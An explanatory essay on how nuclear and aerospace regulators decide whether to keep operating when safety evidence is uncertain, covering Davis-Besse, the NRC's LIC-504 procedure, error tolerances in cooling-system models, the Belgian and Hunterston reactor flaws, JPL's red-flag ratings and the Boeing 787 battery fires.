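The NRC had no procedure for deciding whether to shut down a plant in this situation, so its staff borrowed the five principles it used to review licence changes. The plant should comply with the regulations. It should have enough *defence in depth*, meaning several barriers, so that one failure does not lead to a disaster. It should keep adequate *safety margins*, the gap between the stress on a part and the stress that would break it. Any added risk should be small, and the operator should monitor the results. In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse satisfied only the first principle, compliance with the regulations.

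NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year, using the agency's power to act on potentially hazardous conditions. In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could offer anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002. Until then it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

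One NRC official called these measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff gave more credit to the assigned operator, but the NRC later learned that this person would have other duties.

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles. In March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of them. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the head's steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

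In 2004 the NRC estimated that the Davis-Besse reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before its head failed. Engineers who advised the GAO described two laboratory tests on a spare head with an artificial cavity. The head failed at 2,000 pounds per square inch in one test, below Davis-Besse's operating pressure of 2,185, and at 2,700 in the other.

### What the risk estimate left out

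In 2001 the NRC estimated how much the nozzle cracks added to the *core damage frequency*, the yearly chance that the fuel would be seriously damaged. It put the chance of a nozzle breaking off at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would lead to core damage at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of about 54 in a million a year, or 7 in a million over seven weeks. The staff rounded this down to 5 in a million.

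The 1 in 50 estimate was partly a matter of judgment. FirstEnergy had calculated about 1 in 390 by assuming that earlier inspections would have caught 95% of the leaks in the nozzles they covered. It had also left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head because it thought they could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. Three of them turned out to have cracks, including one of the dangerous kind. The NRC did not count the earlier inspections, which raised the estimated chance to about 1 in 29 a year, and then lowered it to 1 in 50 as a best estimate. It did not calculate a range. The GAO's advisers thought the figure was so uncertain that its value was doubtful.

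The most serious omission was corrosion. NRC staff believed that water leaking from a hot reactor would flash into steam and leave dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode steel. The GAO's advisers replied that evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid. Published industry tests had found that the concentrated acid could corrode steel by several inches a year at about the reactor's temperature.

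In its defence, the NRC (2004) said that leaks at the six similar plants had left small dry deposits and no corrosion, and that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the head. It added that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same cavity. That is true, and the cavity had been growing for years before anyone asked for a delay, but it does not show that the extra seven weeks of operation were safe.

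The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at 6 in 1,000. This is about 110 times the yearly figure from 2001, but the two estimates cover different faults. The later one includes two problems that FirstEnergy identified after the shutdown: debris that could have blocked the emergency cooling system's water supply, and a design flaw in the emergency pumps. For the damaged head alone, the analysis gives only a lower bound on the added risk of 100 in a million, about twice the 2001 estimate.

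The two analyses are easier to compare on the chance of losing cooling water. In 2001 the NRC considered only a medium-sized hole and put the chance at 2% a year. The later analysis put it at 1.5%, so the first estimate was about right for the accident it covered. But the later analysis also gave a 17% chance of a small hole and a 3% chance of a large one, which brought the total chance of losing water through a hole to about one in five in a single year. More precise data on how nozzles break would not have revealed this, because most of the danger came from a kind of damage the staff had left out.

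### The GAO's criticism

The GAO objected that the NRC had used guidance meant for another purpose, applied it loosely and kept no proper record, but it did not say that the agency had made the wrong decision, given what it knew. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year later. The agency's own inspector general concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and the GAO found nothing in the records to settle the question.

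The GAO and the NRC also disagreed about whether the estimated risk had been acceptable. Under its guidance, the NRC generally rejects a licence change that adds 10 in a million or more to a plant's core damage frequency. The GAO pointed out that the estimate for Davis-Besse was 54 in a million, enough to roughly double the plant's normal risk. The NRC replied that this figure assumed a full year of operation, and that running for seven weeks raised the year's average by only about 5 in a million.

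The NRC was right that seven weeks of operation carries less risk than a year. But its guidance calls for further analysis of any increase in risk between 1 and 10 in a million. The guidance is also written for lasting changes to a plant, so it is little help in judging how much risk is acceptable for a few weeks. The NRC had a limit of 0.5 in a million for temporarily relaxing a licence condition, and the estimate was ten times that. The NRC said this limit applied only to equipment that was out of service. If so, it had no numerical limit that clearly fitted the decision.

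The GAO's strongest criticism was that the NRC had been unwilling to order a shutdown without direct evidence of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down. The NRC replied that there had been no legal objection to the draft order. The law therefore did not require the agency to wait for proof.

The GAO recommended a written procedure for shutdown decisions that would list and weight the relevant factors and set standards for the evidence. The borrowed guidance did not specify which of the five principles mattered most, or what to do if a plant failed some of them. Some officials had also relied heavily on the risk estimate, while one had ignored it.

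The NRC rejected the recommendation. It said its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and its most senior managers should decide the unusual ones. By then it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

### How LIC-504 works

The NRC issued the first version of its procedure for these decisions, LIC-504, in 2004, according to Weerakkody and Regner (2021) in *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Practices in Risk-Informed Evaluation of Emergent Issues*. The fifth revision is the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020). The agency uses the procedure mainly when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is more likely than it had thought. The team applying it must include at least a risk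 analyst and an expert on the problem.

The team first asks whether the NRC must act at once to make the plant safe. If so, the agency uses its separate procedure for safety orders, and LIC-504 must not delay that action. The team looks for serious damage to the plant's backup barriers and for a loss of safety margin that affects the whole plant, such as a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse condition would cause a sudden failure. It also considers public confidence in nuclear power, the NRC's reputation and the radiation that workers might receive while dealing with the problem.

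There are two numerical guides for immediate action. One is a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1,000 a year or more with the fault present. The other is a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 or more of a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. If the team decides immediate action is unnecessary, it must record why within a month.

The team then decides whether the problem has very low safety significance and so needs no further analysis. To qualify, the problem must add less than 1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency and less than 1 in 10 million per year to the large early release frequency, and it must leave the barriers and margins nearly intact. For anything more serious, the team compares possible responses using the same five principles that the staff borrowed in 2001. This can take three months to a year.

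The thresholds have changed over time. The NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2014) defined a minor problem more strictly and had more numerical guides for immediate action.

| | 2014 revision | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action: core damage frequency | About 1 in 1,000 a year | Same |
| Immediate action: large early release frequency | About 1 in 10,000 a year | Same |
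| Immediate action: total added chance of core damage while the fault lasts | About 1 in 20,000 | No longer a guide for immediate action |
| Very low significance: added core damage frequency | Below 1 in 10 million a year | Below 1 in a million a year |
| Public confidence and the NRC's reputation | Not listed | Listed |

The NRC loosened the definition of a minor problem to match its other guidance. It also dropped the limit on total added risk, which may matter more because that limit took account of how long a fault would last. Suppose a fault adds a risk of 500 in a million per year and the plant will run with it for seven weeks. The total added risk is about 65 in a million, above the 2014 guide of 50. Under the 2020 revision, neither numerical guide for immediate action would apply unless the plant was already unusually risky or a large early release was likely.

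The guide on public confidence is hard to defend because it has little to do with whether a reactor is dangerous. It could also support either decision, since a shutdown might reassure people or alarm them. Worker exposure is an odd item in a list of reasons to act because it is usually a reason to avoid a repair or inspection. LIC-504 says elsewhere that operators cannot use worker exposure as an excuse to skip necessary safety work.

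### Would it have stopped Davis-Besse?

The numbers alone would not have led to a shutdown. Adding the 2001 estimate to the plant's normal risk gives a core damage frequency of at most about 120 in a million a year, roughly an eighth of the guide for immediate action. An estimate that included corrosion might also have stayed below that guide, because the NRC later gave only a lower bound of 100 in a million for the risk added by the head alone.

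The guides on barriers and margins fit the case much better. A cavity that reaches a thin, bulging lining is an obvious cliff edge. Nobody knew about the cavity in 2001, but the staff had already concluded that they could not confirm the barriers and margins were adequate. LIC-504 would have given them a recognised reason to ask for a shutdown, and managers who disagreed would have had to explain why within a month instead of a year. The managers could still have accepted FirstEnergy's offer, because the guides are only suggestions.

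The GAO had asked the NRC to give each factor a fixed weight, but the NRC did not. LIC-504 explains that a formal method of combining the factors is difficult to devise because they can be so different. Instead, the team records each factor clearly enough for the manager to see how it affected the decision.

The NRC was probably right to reject fixed weights. They would let a low risk estimate make up for a damaged barrier, which is dangerous when the estimate is low because someone has left out part of the risk. Weights chosen for cracked nozzles might also make little sense for a flood or an electrical fire. But fixed weights would prevent managers who wanted to avoid an expensive shutdown from giving more weight to whichever factors favoured waiting. A written record is weaker protection against this, since the managers' own staff write it, but it lets outsiders check the reasoning later.

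The GAO also asked for standards of evidence, which mattered more at Davis-Besse, but the NRC did less about that request. Under LIC-504, a team that recommends against immediate action is expected to show that the problem is below the thresholds, usually with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. But under it, NRC staff must also overcome a presumption that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the regulations. The 2014 revision included an instruction for teams to make conservative assessments when information was inadequate. The 2020 list of guides omits that instruction, although Weerakkody and Regner still described it as part of the process in 2021.

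The NRC could adopt a clearer rule for cases in which only a shutdown can provide the missing evidence. If similar plants have a fault and the operator has not properly checked for it, the NRC could assume that the operator's plant has it too. In 2001 the NRC would have assumed that the Davis-Besse reactor vessel was leaking, and the plant's licence did not allow it to keep running with such a leak. The drawback is that some sound reactors would have to shut down for inspections that found nothing.

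### Electrical arcing faults

Some LIC-504 reviews, including one of high-energy arcing faults, have also led to decisions to let reactors keep running. In such a fault, current jumps through the air between conductors and releases enough heat to cause an explosion and fire. At the Maanshan plant in Taiwan in 2001, an arcing fault and the separate failure of a backup generator left one reactor without its normal and emergency AC power for about two hours.

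A 2013 international report described 48 high energy arcing faults at nuclear plants, about a tenth of the fires in its database. Later tests suggested that existing risk models might be wrong about how far the damage spreads. Weerakkody's *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault* describes how the NRC began a LIC-504 review in 2021 and compared the existing method with a new one at two American plants.

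At the first plant, the estimated core damage frequency from arcing faults fell from 14 to 2.2 per million years of reactor operation, because the new method took into account the fire barriers around the cables and the plant's equipment cut off faults quickly. At the second plant, the estimate rose from 0.5 to 34 per million years, because faults in the metal ducts that carry electrical conductors could damage a larger area than the old method assumed, and that area contained more cables.

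The team also made a rough estimate for American plants in general. Six significant arcing faults had occurred in about 1,200 reactor-years, or one every 200. The team assumed that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, a deliberately high figure. This gives an average chance of core damage of 5 in a million per reactor per year. In 2022 the NRC decided that new requirements were unnecessary and chose to send operators an information notice about the risks and the new method. Operators are expected to consider such a notice, but it cannot impose requirements.

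There was no good case for a general shutdown, since even the second plant was far below the guide for immediate action. But Weerakkody stresses that the risk varies greatly from plant to plant, so one plant might be at 34 in a million even though the average is 5. He points out that the second plant used a simpler, more pessimistic model, so its true risk may be lower. He also says that risk could increase significantly at plants whose equipment is slow to cut off a fault. The NRC could have used a generic letter to ask those plants to calculate their risk and report the results, but as of December 2021 it had not issued a generic letter since 2016.

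The NRC also chose an information notice after a storm in August 2020 cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa for about 23 hours and clogged part of its cooling water supply with debris. A LIC-504 study estimated the added risk from such storms at eight representative plants. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 34 in a million a year with the portable emergency equipment that plants acquired after the Fukushima accident. Without that equipment, the highest estimate was 270 in a million a year, still well below the guide for immediate action.

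### LIC-504 and the recent reforms

The 2020 revision of LIC-504 was due for review on 9 March 2025, its certification date. Missing that date would probably not cancel the procedure, but it is unclear whether the NRC has since renewed, revised or replaced it. The agency's legal power to order a shutdown does not depend on LIC-504.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance, with final versions due within 18 months. The order called for revised safety thresholds, with definite values based on data where feasible, so that reactor safety assessments would focus on realistic risks. It did not set new figures for shutdown decisions, and it is unclear whether the resulting changes have affected the figures in LIC-504.

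The order also directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its routine programme for overseeing reactors. The limit for a minor problem in LIC-504, an added risk of 1 in a million a year, comes from the scale the programme uses to grade inspection findings. If the NRC relaxes that scale, it may also relax LIC-504, which it can do without a new regulation because LIC-504 is an internal instruction.

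## How wrong a validated safety model may be

Besides LIC-504, the NRC has a rule for errors found in a safety calculation before anything has gone wrong. The rule covers the emergency systems that would cool the fuel if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. No commercial reactor has had the worst accident of this kind, a sudden break in its largest coolant pipe, so there is no record of how these systems perform in one. Operators rely instead on computer models that engineers have checked against smaller experiments.

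### The 50-degree rule

Thin metal tubes called cladding hold the fuel. If cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and it may shatter when cold water returns. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, title 10, section 50.46) limits the peak cladding temperature that the model predicts to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It also limits how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen forms.

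An operator who changes the model or finds an error in it must estimate the effect on the predicted peak. A change or error is significant if it moves the peak by more than 50°F in either direction. Operators must also add up the smaller ones without letting increases and decreases cancel, and together these become significant once the total passes 50°F. Here is an invented example:

| Change or error | Effect on predicted peak | Net effect so far | Total under the rule |
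|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fuel property | +20°F | +20°F | 20°F |
| Coding mistake | −15°F | +5°F | 35°F |
| New pump data | +10°F | +15°F | 45°F |
| Wrong input | −12°F | +3°F | 57°F |

The prediction has moved by only 3°F, but the operator must still report a significant error. This is sensible because errors that cancel in one accident may add up in another, and a model with four known errors may well have others. The NRC added these reporting requirements in 1988. According to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, it did so because a significant error raises doubts about the whole model, and because even a trivial one means the operator is no longer using exactly what the agency approved.

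Operators report small errors once a year. They must report a significant one within 30 days, along with a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action. If a correction takes the prediction past 2,200°F or another limit, the operator must also propose immediate steps to comply. A plant with a predicted peak of 1,700°F must therefore report a 60°F error within 30 days, even though it is far below the limit. If the predicted peak is 2,190°F, a correction that adds 15°F puts the plant over the limit, so the operator must propose immediate steps.

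The new analysis can come long after the report. The NRC has accepted schedules of up to four years, and operators can revise them. Complying with the rule also doesn't reveal errors in the limits themselves. Research has shown that cladding can become brittle with less oxidation than the rule allows. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits, but the agency never made them final.

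### The 2026 proposal

Section 50.46 had not been amended since August 2007, according to the eCFR text current to 17 July 2026. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative, section 50.46a. It would keep the 50°F tolerance for pipe breaks up to a certain size and add a similar tolerance for oxidation, because an error can prolong high temperatures without raising the peak temperature. Operators would have 60 days to report a significant error, and could propose their own definition of "significant" for larger breaks. The proposal would also move the 2,200°F limit into guidance.

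The proposal was not yet final on 22 October. The NRC completed a different rule that day, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under President Trump's order. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency intended to publish the final version of the proposal on 23 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

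The proposal may weaken the running total. After reporting its small errors for the year, an operator would measure later errors from the corrected prediction. If that restarts the total, a 40°F error every year for five years could move the prediction by 200°F without any of the errors counting as significant. The NRC would still receive five annual reports, but its staff would have to notice the pattern themselves.

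Operators could also change some of their methods without NRC review if they adopted a programme for checking their models. The operator's own quality assurance staff could confirm the checks on low-risk models, and an outside organisation could confirm those on medium-risk models. Only high-risk models would need NRC approval. The risk level depends partly on how likely the model is to be wrong, which is hard to judge before someone has reviewed it.

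### What 59 runs can prove

Operators may use a realistic model if they account for its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The NRC accepts a probability of 95%. Engineers estimate this probability from a limited number of computer runs, so they usually also aim for 95% confidence that the true probability is at least that high. This is called the 95/95 standard.

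Each run simulates one accident. The computer picks random values for things that engineers don't know exactly, such as how quickly heat passes from the cladding to the steam, and calculates the peak temperature. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. The chance that n runs all stay below T is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. After 59 runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the hottest one was above T. If that run stayed under 2,200°F, they can be just as confident that T is under 2,200°F.

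Engineers need 59 runs whether the model has ten uncertain inputs or a hundred, and they don't have to know how the results are distributed. But 59 is enough only when they check one limit and use the hottest run as the estimate. That run may be unusually hot by chance, so engineers sometimes do 93 runs and use the second-hottest instead. To cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together, the usual method takes 124 runs.

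The method also assumes that engineers accept the first set of runs. Suppose that 5% of possible accidents would exceed the limit, so the design only just fails the standard. It would still pass a single set of 59 runs 4.8% of the time. If engineers ran ten sets and submitted the best, its chance of passing would be 39%.

The standard doesn't cover errors that every run shares. If the model underestimates every peak by 100°F, a hottest run of 2,150°F should have been 2,250°F, and doing 59,000 runs instead of 59 wouldn't correct it. The error might come from a coding mistake, a formula applied outside the conditions in which engineers had tested it, or a physical process that nobody knew about when the NRC approved the model. Engineers can account for a known uncertainty by varying it as another input, but they can't vary something they haven't thought of. The 95% therefore holds only if the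 model is sound, as in Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations.

### Brittle steel at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

Measurements can reveal an error that nobody suspected. In June 2012 inspectors found thousands of flaws in the steel pressure vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian reactor, and three months later similar flaws in Tihange 2. The operator, Electrabel, concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes, small cracks that can form in steel during manufacture. Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC) let both reactors restart in May 2013 but required further tests.

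Radiation gradually makes a vessel more brittle by raising the temperature below which its steel may snap instead of stretching. If this temperature rises too far, a flaw could spread when cold emergency water hits the hot vessel. Electrabel predicted the rise with a French formula and added 50°C in case the flakes made the steel more sensitive to radiation. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) explains that the regulator thought this was cautious enough but wanted experiments to confirm it.

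The only flaked steel available came from VB395, a French steam generator part that had failed inspection during manufacture and had a chemical composition similar to that of the vessels. Researchers irradiated samples to a dose equivalent to more than 40 years of operation. In March 2014 the first results showed that the samples were much more brittle than Electrabel had predicted, and Electrabel immediately shut down both reactors.

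A second round of tests confirmed the result and made a fault in the test conditions unlikely. Electrabel then tested flaked steel from a German vessel part that the manufacturer had rejected in 1971. It behaved as predicted, and so did unflaked samples from the Belgian vessels. Within VB395, steel between the flakes was about as brittle as steel at their tips. FANC concluded that the flakes had probably not caused the result and that VB395 was an outlier, although nobody had found out why.

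This conclusion was awkward because Electrabel had used VB395 to represent the vessels until it gave a bad result. Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, agreed that the vessels were probably unaffected, but said the claim "does not rely on a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". Normal results from two parts of Doel 3 with fewer flakes could not rule out the problem in the parts with the most flakes.

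FANC relied on safety margins as well as the outlier argument. Electrabel replaced the 50°C margin with an equation that added all of VB395's unexplained embrittlement to the prediction for the vessels. Eight of nine outside experts accepted this in April 2015. The ninth thought the margins might still be too small, partly because the flaked zones might have been more brittle from the start. The International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015) includes an annex on that concern. FANC partly agreed with the ninth expert and refused to accept the equation in May, but accepted it in June after Electrabel had added another 10°C.

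FANC also hired the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to do independent calculations. In a first, deliberately pessimistic check, Electrabel had cleared 99.75% of the flaws and Oak Ridge cleared 99.97%. More detailed analysis cleared the rest. According to *Overview of the Doel 3 and Tihange 2 Reactor Pressure Vessel*, FANC allowed the restart on 17 November 2015, 20 months after the shutdown. Both reactors closed permanently at 40 years old, in 2022 and 2023.

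Adding the embrittlement of VB395, a rejected piece of steel, was a sensible precaution, but it assumed that the vessels could be no worse than that one piece. Bel V treated the VB395 figure as an upper bound and added no uncertainty to it, although nobody could be sure the vessels were no worse without knowing the cause of the embrittlement.

*Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (2016), a study by Ilse Tweer for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, challenged the restart. In Tweer's view, Electrabel had not proved that the flaws dated from manufacture or that they had not grown. Inspectors reported many more flaws in 2014 than in 2012, mainly because they used more sensitive equipment. They saw no growth when they compared the two inspections at the same settings, but the reactors had run for only about nine months in between. FANC had acknowledged that this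 was too short to prove the flaws were stable, and it required another inspection after the next fuel cycle and then at least one every three years.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

At the Hunterston B power station in Scotland, each of the two reactors had a core of stacked graphite bricks with channels for fuel and control rods. Radiation makes graphite shrink and crack. If enough bricks cracked, the channels could bend, particularly in an earthquake, and stop the control rods from going in. The first cracks of this kind appeared in 2014, in a few bricks that engineers knew to be susceptible, according to the BBC's *Hunterston B nuclear reactor to restart after 'cracks' closure*. By October 2015 they had spread to ordinary bricks.

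The operator, EDF, had shown that a reactor core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this the damage tolerance level, meaning the most damage that engineers have so far shown to be acceptable. The core might well survive more. As a precaution, EDF could operate a reactor only if its core had no more than 350 cracked bricks.

ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) describes three possible responses that EDF set out before it inspected Reactor 3 in March 2018. If the results were within expectations, the reactor could run until September, but if they were only broadly within expectations, it might have to stop sooner. The third response was for results outside the existing safety case.

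Inspectors found more than 350 cracked bricks. They also discovered that a crack opening in one brick could crack others, an effect EDF had not included in its predictions. Some bricks looked likely to split into three or more pieces, and some had shed debris that might block the flow of coolant. EDF had considered this kind of splitting eight years earlier but had never shown that a reactor could run safely with it. Reactor 3 stayed shut for 29 months.

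Reactor 4 was about nine months younger and still had fewer than 350 cracked bricks, but it would soon have passed that number. EDF asked to raise the allowance to 700 and the damage tolerance level to 1,331. In August 2019 ONR let Reactor 4 run for four months on that basis.

ONR's graphite inspector accepted the new prediction partly because Reactor 3 had already shown what an older core looked like. EDF's latest analysis indicated that the control rods would still enter the core during an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. But the inspector noted that some of EDF's past predictions had been "not wholly accurate", and ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) described the reactor's longer-term condition as uncertain. ONR (2020) let Reactor 3 restart for about six months, and ONR (2021) allowed both reactors to run for a final six months or so. The station closed in January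 2022.

The Celtic League, a campaign group, complained that the regulator had allowed EDF to relax the safety margins instead of showing that the reactor was safe. In a statement carried in Transceltic's *Hunterston*, the group correctly noted that the allowance had doubled, although the new allowance was still only about half the damage tolerance level. However, EDF could now run the reactor with 700 cracked bricks, the most it had previously been able to justify at all. The remaining margin depended entirely on the new analysis, and some of that margin came from a revised model of the building that predicted less shaking.

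The new allowance was also a poor test of EDF's prediction. EDF was 99% confident that Reactor 4 would have no more than 467 cracked bricks after four months. If inspectors had found 600, the reactor would have been within its allowance, but the prediction would have been badly wrong. The American rule avoids this problem by setting separate limits for the temperature and for errors in predicting it. ONR could have done the same by requiring EDF to explain any count above 467. The short operating period gave some protection because an error had less time to grow.

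### When the tolerance keeps moving

If a company can get its limit raised after every breach, no measurement can count against its model. Suppose a model predicts that the number of cracks will grow by 10% a year, the regulator allows growth of 15%, and the actual growth is 30%. Each year the count is 13% over the limit, the company offers an explanation, and the regulator sets a new limit 15% above the latest count. After five years there are 3.7 times as many cracks as at the start, whereas the original limit would have allowed only twice as many. The regulator never had to approve an increase that large, because each decision concerned a breach of only 13%.

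A running total from the original prediction would show the pattern, as long as nobody reset it. It wouldn't show whether a higher limit was justified, as it sometimes is. The limit of 350 at Hunterston reflected how much analysis EDF had done by then. A regulator that never raised such a limit would give companies little reason to improve their models.

A revision is more convincing if the explanation for the breach leads to a new prediction that could prove wrong, as Le Verrier's did for Neptune. EDF's discovery that cracks could cause other cracks had consequences that inspectors could look for in Reactor 4. It also helps if the reactor is shut down during the revision, as happened at Reactor 3 and in Belgium, because the company can't keep running it while arguing for a higher limit.

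The Belgian response was also stricter. Electrabel had to make its prediction more pessimistic by the full size of the unexplained discrepancy, then show that the steel's critical temperature would still stay below 132°C at 40 years. At Hunterston, EDF also made its prediction more pessimistic, but ONR let it raise the limit. A regulator could require companies to separate correcting the prediction from changing the limit. A company would first compare the corrected prediction with the old limit, and stop operating if the prediction didn't meet it. The company could then argue for a new limit on evidence that would have justified it even without the breach.

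## Continuing or restarting when the cause is unknown

FANC let the Belgian reactors restart although nobody knew why one piece of French steel had become so brittle. Spacecraft engineers can face the same choice before a launch, and *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), sets out a simple way to record it. JPL used this method on robotic missions including Viking, Voyager and Galileo.

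### Red flags

JPL's engineers report each problem or failure they find and give each report two scores. One measures how much harm the failure would have done in flight. A score of 1 means a negligible effect, 2 means a significant one, such as lost data or a shorter mission, and 3 means a major loss of performance or a catastrophe. Engineers ignore backups when they assign this score, so a failed computer gets the same score whether or not the spacecraft carries a spare.

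The other score is for how well the engineers understand the cause and how sure they are of the fix. The last two columns of this table assume that the effect is significant or major:

| Score | Cause | Fix | Could it recur, in JPL's view? | Red flag at JPL? | Red flag in Goddard's 2019 handbook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain | No | No | No |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain | No | No | Yes |
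| 3 | Known | Uncertain | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if the cause remains uncorrected |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

A red flag doesn't stop a launch, but it requires a written statement of the symptom, the cause, the possible effect on the mission, the fix and the reasons for accepting the residual risk. The project manager and any contractor's manager must sign it. Red flags are also included in monthly reports and later reviews, where managers consider the risk of each one separately and of all of them combined.

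According to JPL, fewer than 5% of reports qualify, so a manager on a project with 2,000 reports would have fewer than 100 to study closely. Because the red-flag rule applies to closed reports, a serious problem could stay off the list as long as nobody closed its report. JPL therefore requires staff to review and score any unrated report that has been open for 60 days.

The list is reliable only if the reports are rated correctly. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* describes one mission on which independent reviewers changed the ratings of 25% of the contractors' reports. A quarter of those, or about 6% of the total, concerned significant or red-flag problems.

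### When a fix can be certain without a cause

A severe failure with an unknown cause is not a red flag at JPL if the engineers are certain of the fix. System engineers still review every report with an unknown cause, but no manager has to accept the risk in writing. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used almost the same scores, and its staff seem to have been unsure about this combination. The main table in Goddard's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) allows "some possibility" that such a problem will recur, while the instructions for the form allow none.

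Engineers can sometimes be confident of a fix without knowing the cause. They might replace a faulty unit with one of a completely different design that removes every suspected cause, or reproduce the failure at will and show that the fix prevents it. Showing this can take many tests. If a fault appears in one test in 20, the 59-run rule applies, and engineers need 59 clean tests after the fix to be confident that the fault has become any rarer. If the fault has happened only once and they can't reproduce it, clean tests are almost no evidence that the fix worked.

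Switching to an identical spare is much less reliable. Leitner's *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005* gives the example of the Landsat-8 satellite, whose thermal sensor has two sets of electronics. About ten months after launch, a current in one set began to rise abnormally. A long investigation couldn't confirm the cause, so controllers switched to the other set. About five months later, an abnormal current appeared there too.

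Engineers at Goddard eventually traced the problem to ceramic capacitors with internal flaws. About half of the spare capacitors from the same batch had similar flaws. Leitner counts six spacecraft that suffered serious anomalies or complete failures because of this manufacturing problem. This is a good reason for JPL to ignore backups when it scores a failure, since a backup of the same design may fail for the same unknown reason.

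Even when engineers find a cause, they may define it too narrowly. In 2007, engineers testing an instrument for NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory found a leaking capacitor. They replaced it but left the others from the same batch in place. The board failed in orbit in 2014, and engineers traced that failure to a capacitor too. The fault was in the batch, but they had treated it as a fault in one part, and they attributed both the leak and the later failure to chance.

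Goddard now defines a red flag more strictly. Its handbook *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019) counts a serious problem as a red flag if engineers can't find or correct its root cause, can't verify that it happened, or can't reproduce it. An unknown cause is therefore enough, however good the fix appears. Goddard extended the handbook for a year in September 2025 without listing any changes, and it is unclear whether Goddard has since renewed or replaced it.

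Leitner also gives advice on running the investigation. Staff should stop work and leave everything as it is, because unplugging a single cable may destroy the only evidence. The investigating board should look for facts that contradict its favourite explanation. If it can't find the cause, it should say so plainly, list the remaining explanations and describe the risk.

The chair of a board may write the report without consensus. Leitner thinks consensus is often not worth the time, but he tells chairs to invite minority reports and consider them seriously. The chair and the dissenter then discuss whether to include the minority view, often as an appendix, and strong objections can go through NASA's formal process for dissent. A minority report shows the manager who has to sign which assumption to examine in an unsettled dispute that a unanimous report might hide.

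A signature records who accepted a risk, but the risk is acceptable only if managers have some reason to expect that people will be safe even if the fault is still there. They may be able to contain the harm if the fault recurs, monitor people closely enough to catch harm early, or avoid the conditions in which the fault appeared. In each of the next three cases, managers relied mainly on one of these approaches.

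### Containment: the Boeing 787's batteries

The Boeing 787 entered service in late 2011 as the first airliner with large lithium-ion batteries. On 7 January 2013, one of these batteries caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, after the passengers had left. On 16 January, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 began smoking in flight over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing, and a few passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day and regulators elsewhere followed, so all 50 aircraft in service stopped flying.

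Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 100,000 flight hours, at least 200 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two events in that time would have been at most about one in 20,000.

Boeing misjudged how a failure would develop. Each battery had eight cells packed closely together. Before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had tested the effect of a short circuit in one cell by driving a nail into it. The cell smoked but didn't set off the others, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell wouldn't spread. In both incidents, a short circuit in one cell spread to other cells.

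The FAA approved a modified battery on 19 April 2013, while investigators still didn't know what had started the failures. Boeing had listed about 80 possible causes and made changes to address groups of them. It put more insulation between the cells, narrowed the charger's voltage range, and tightened manufacturing checks. It also put each battery in a sealed steel box, with a tube to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

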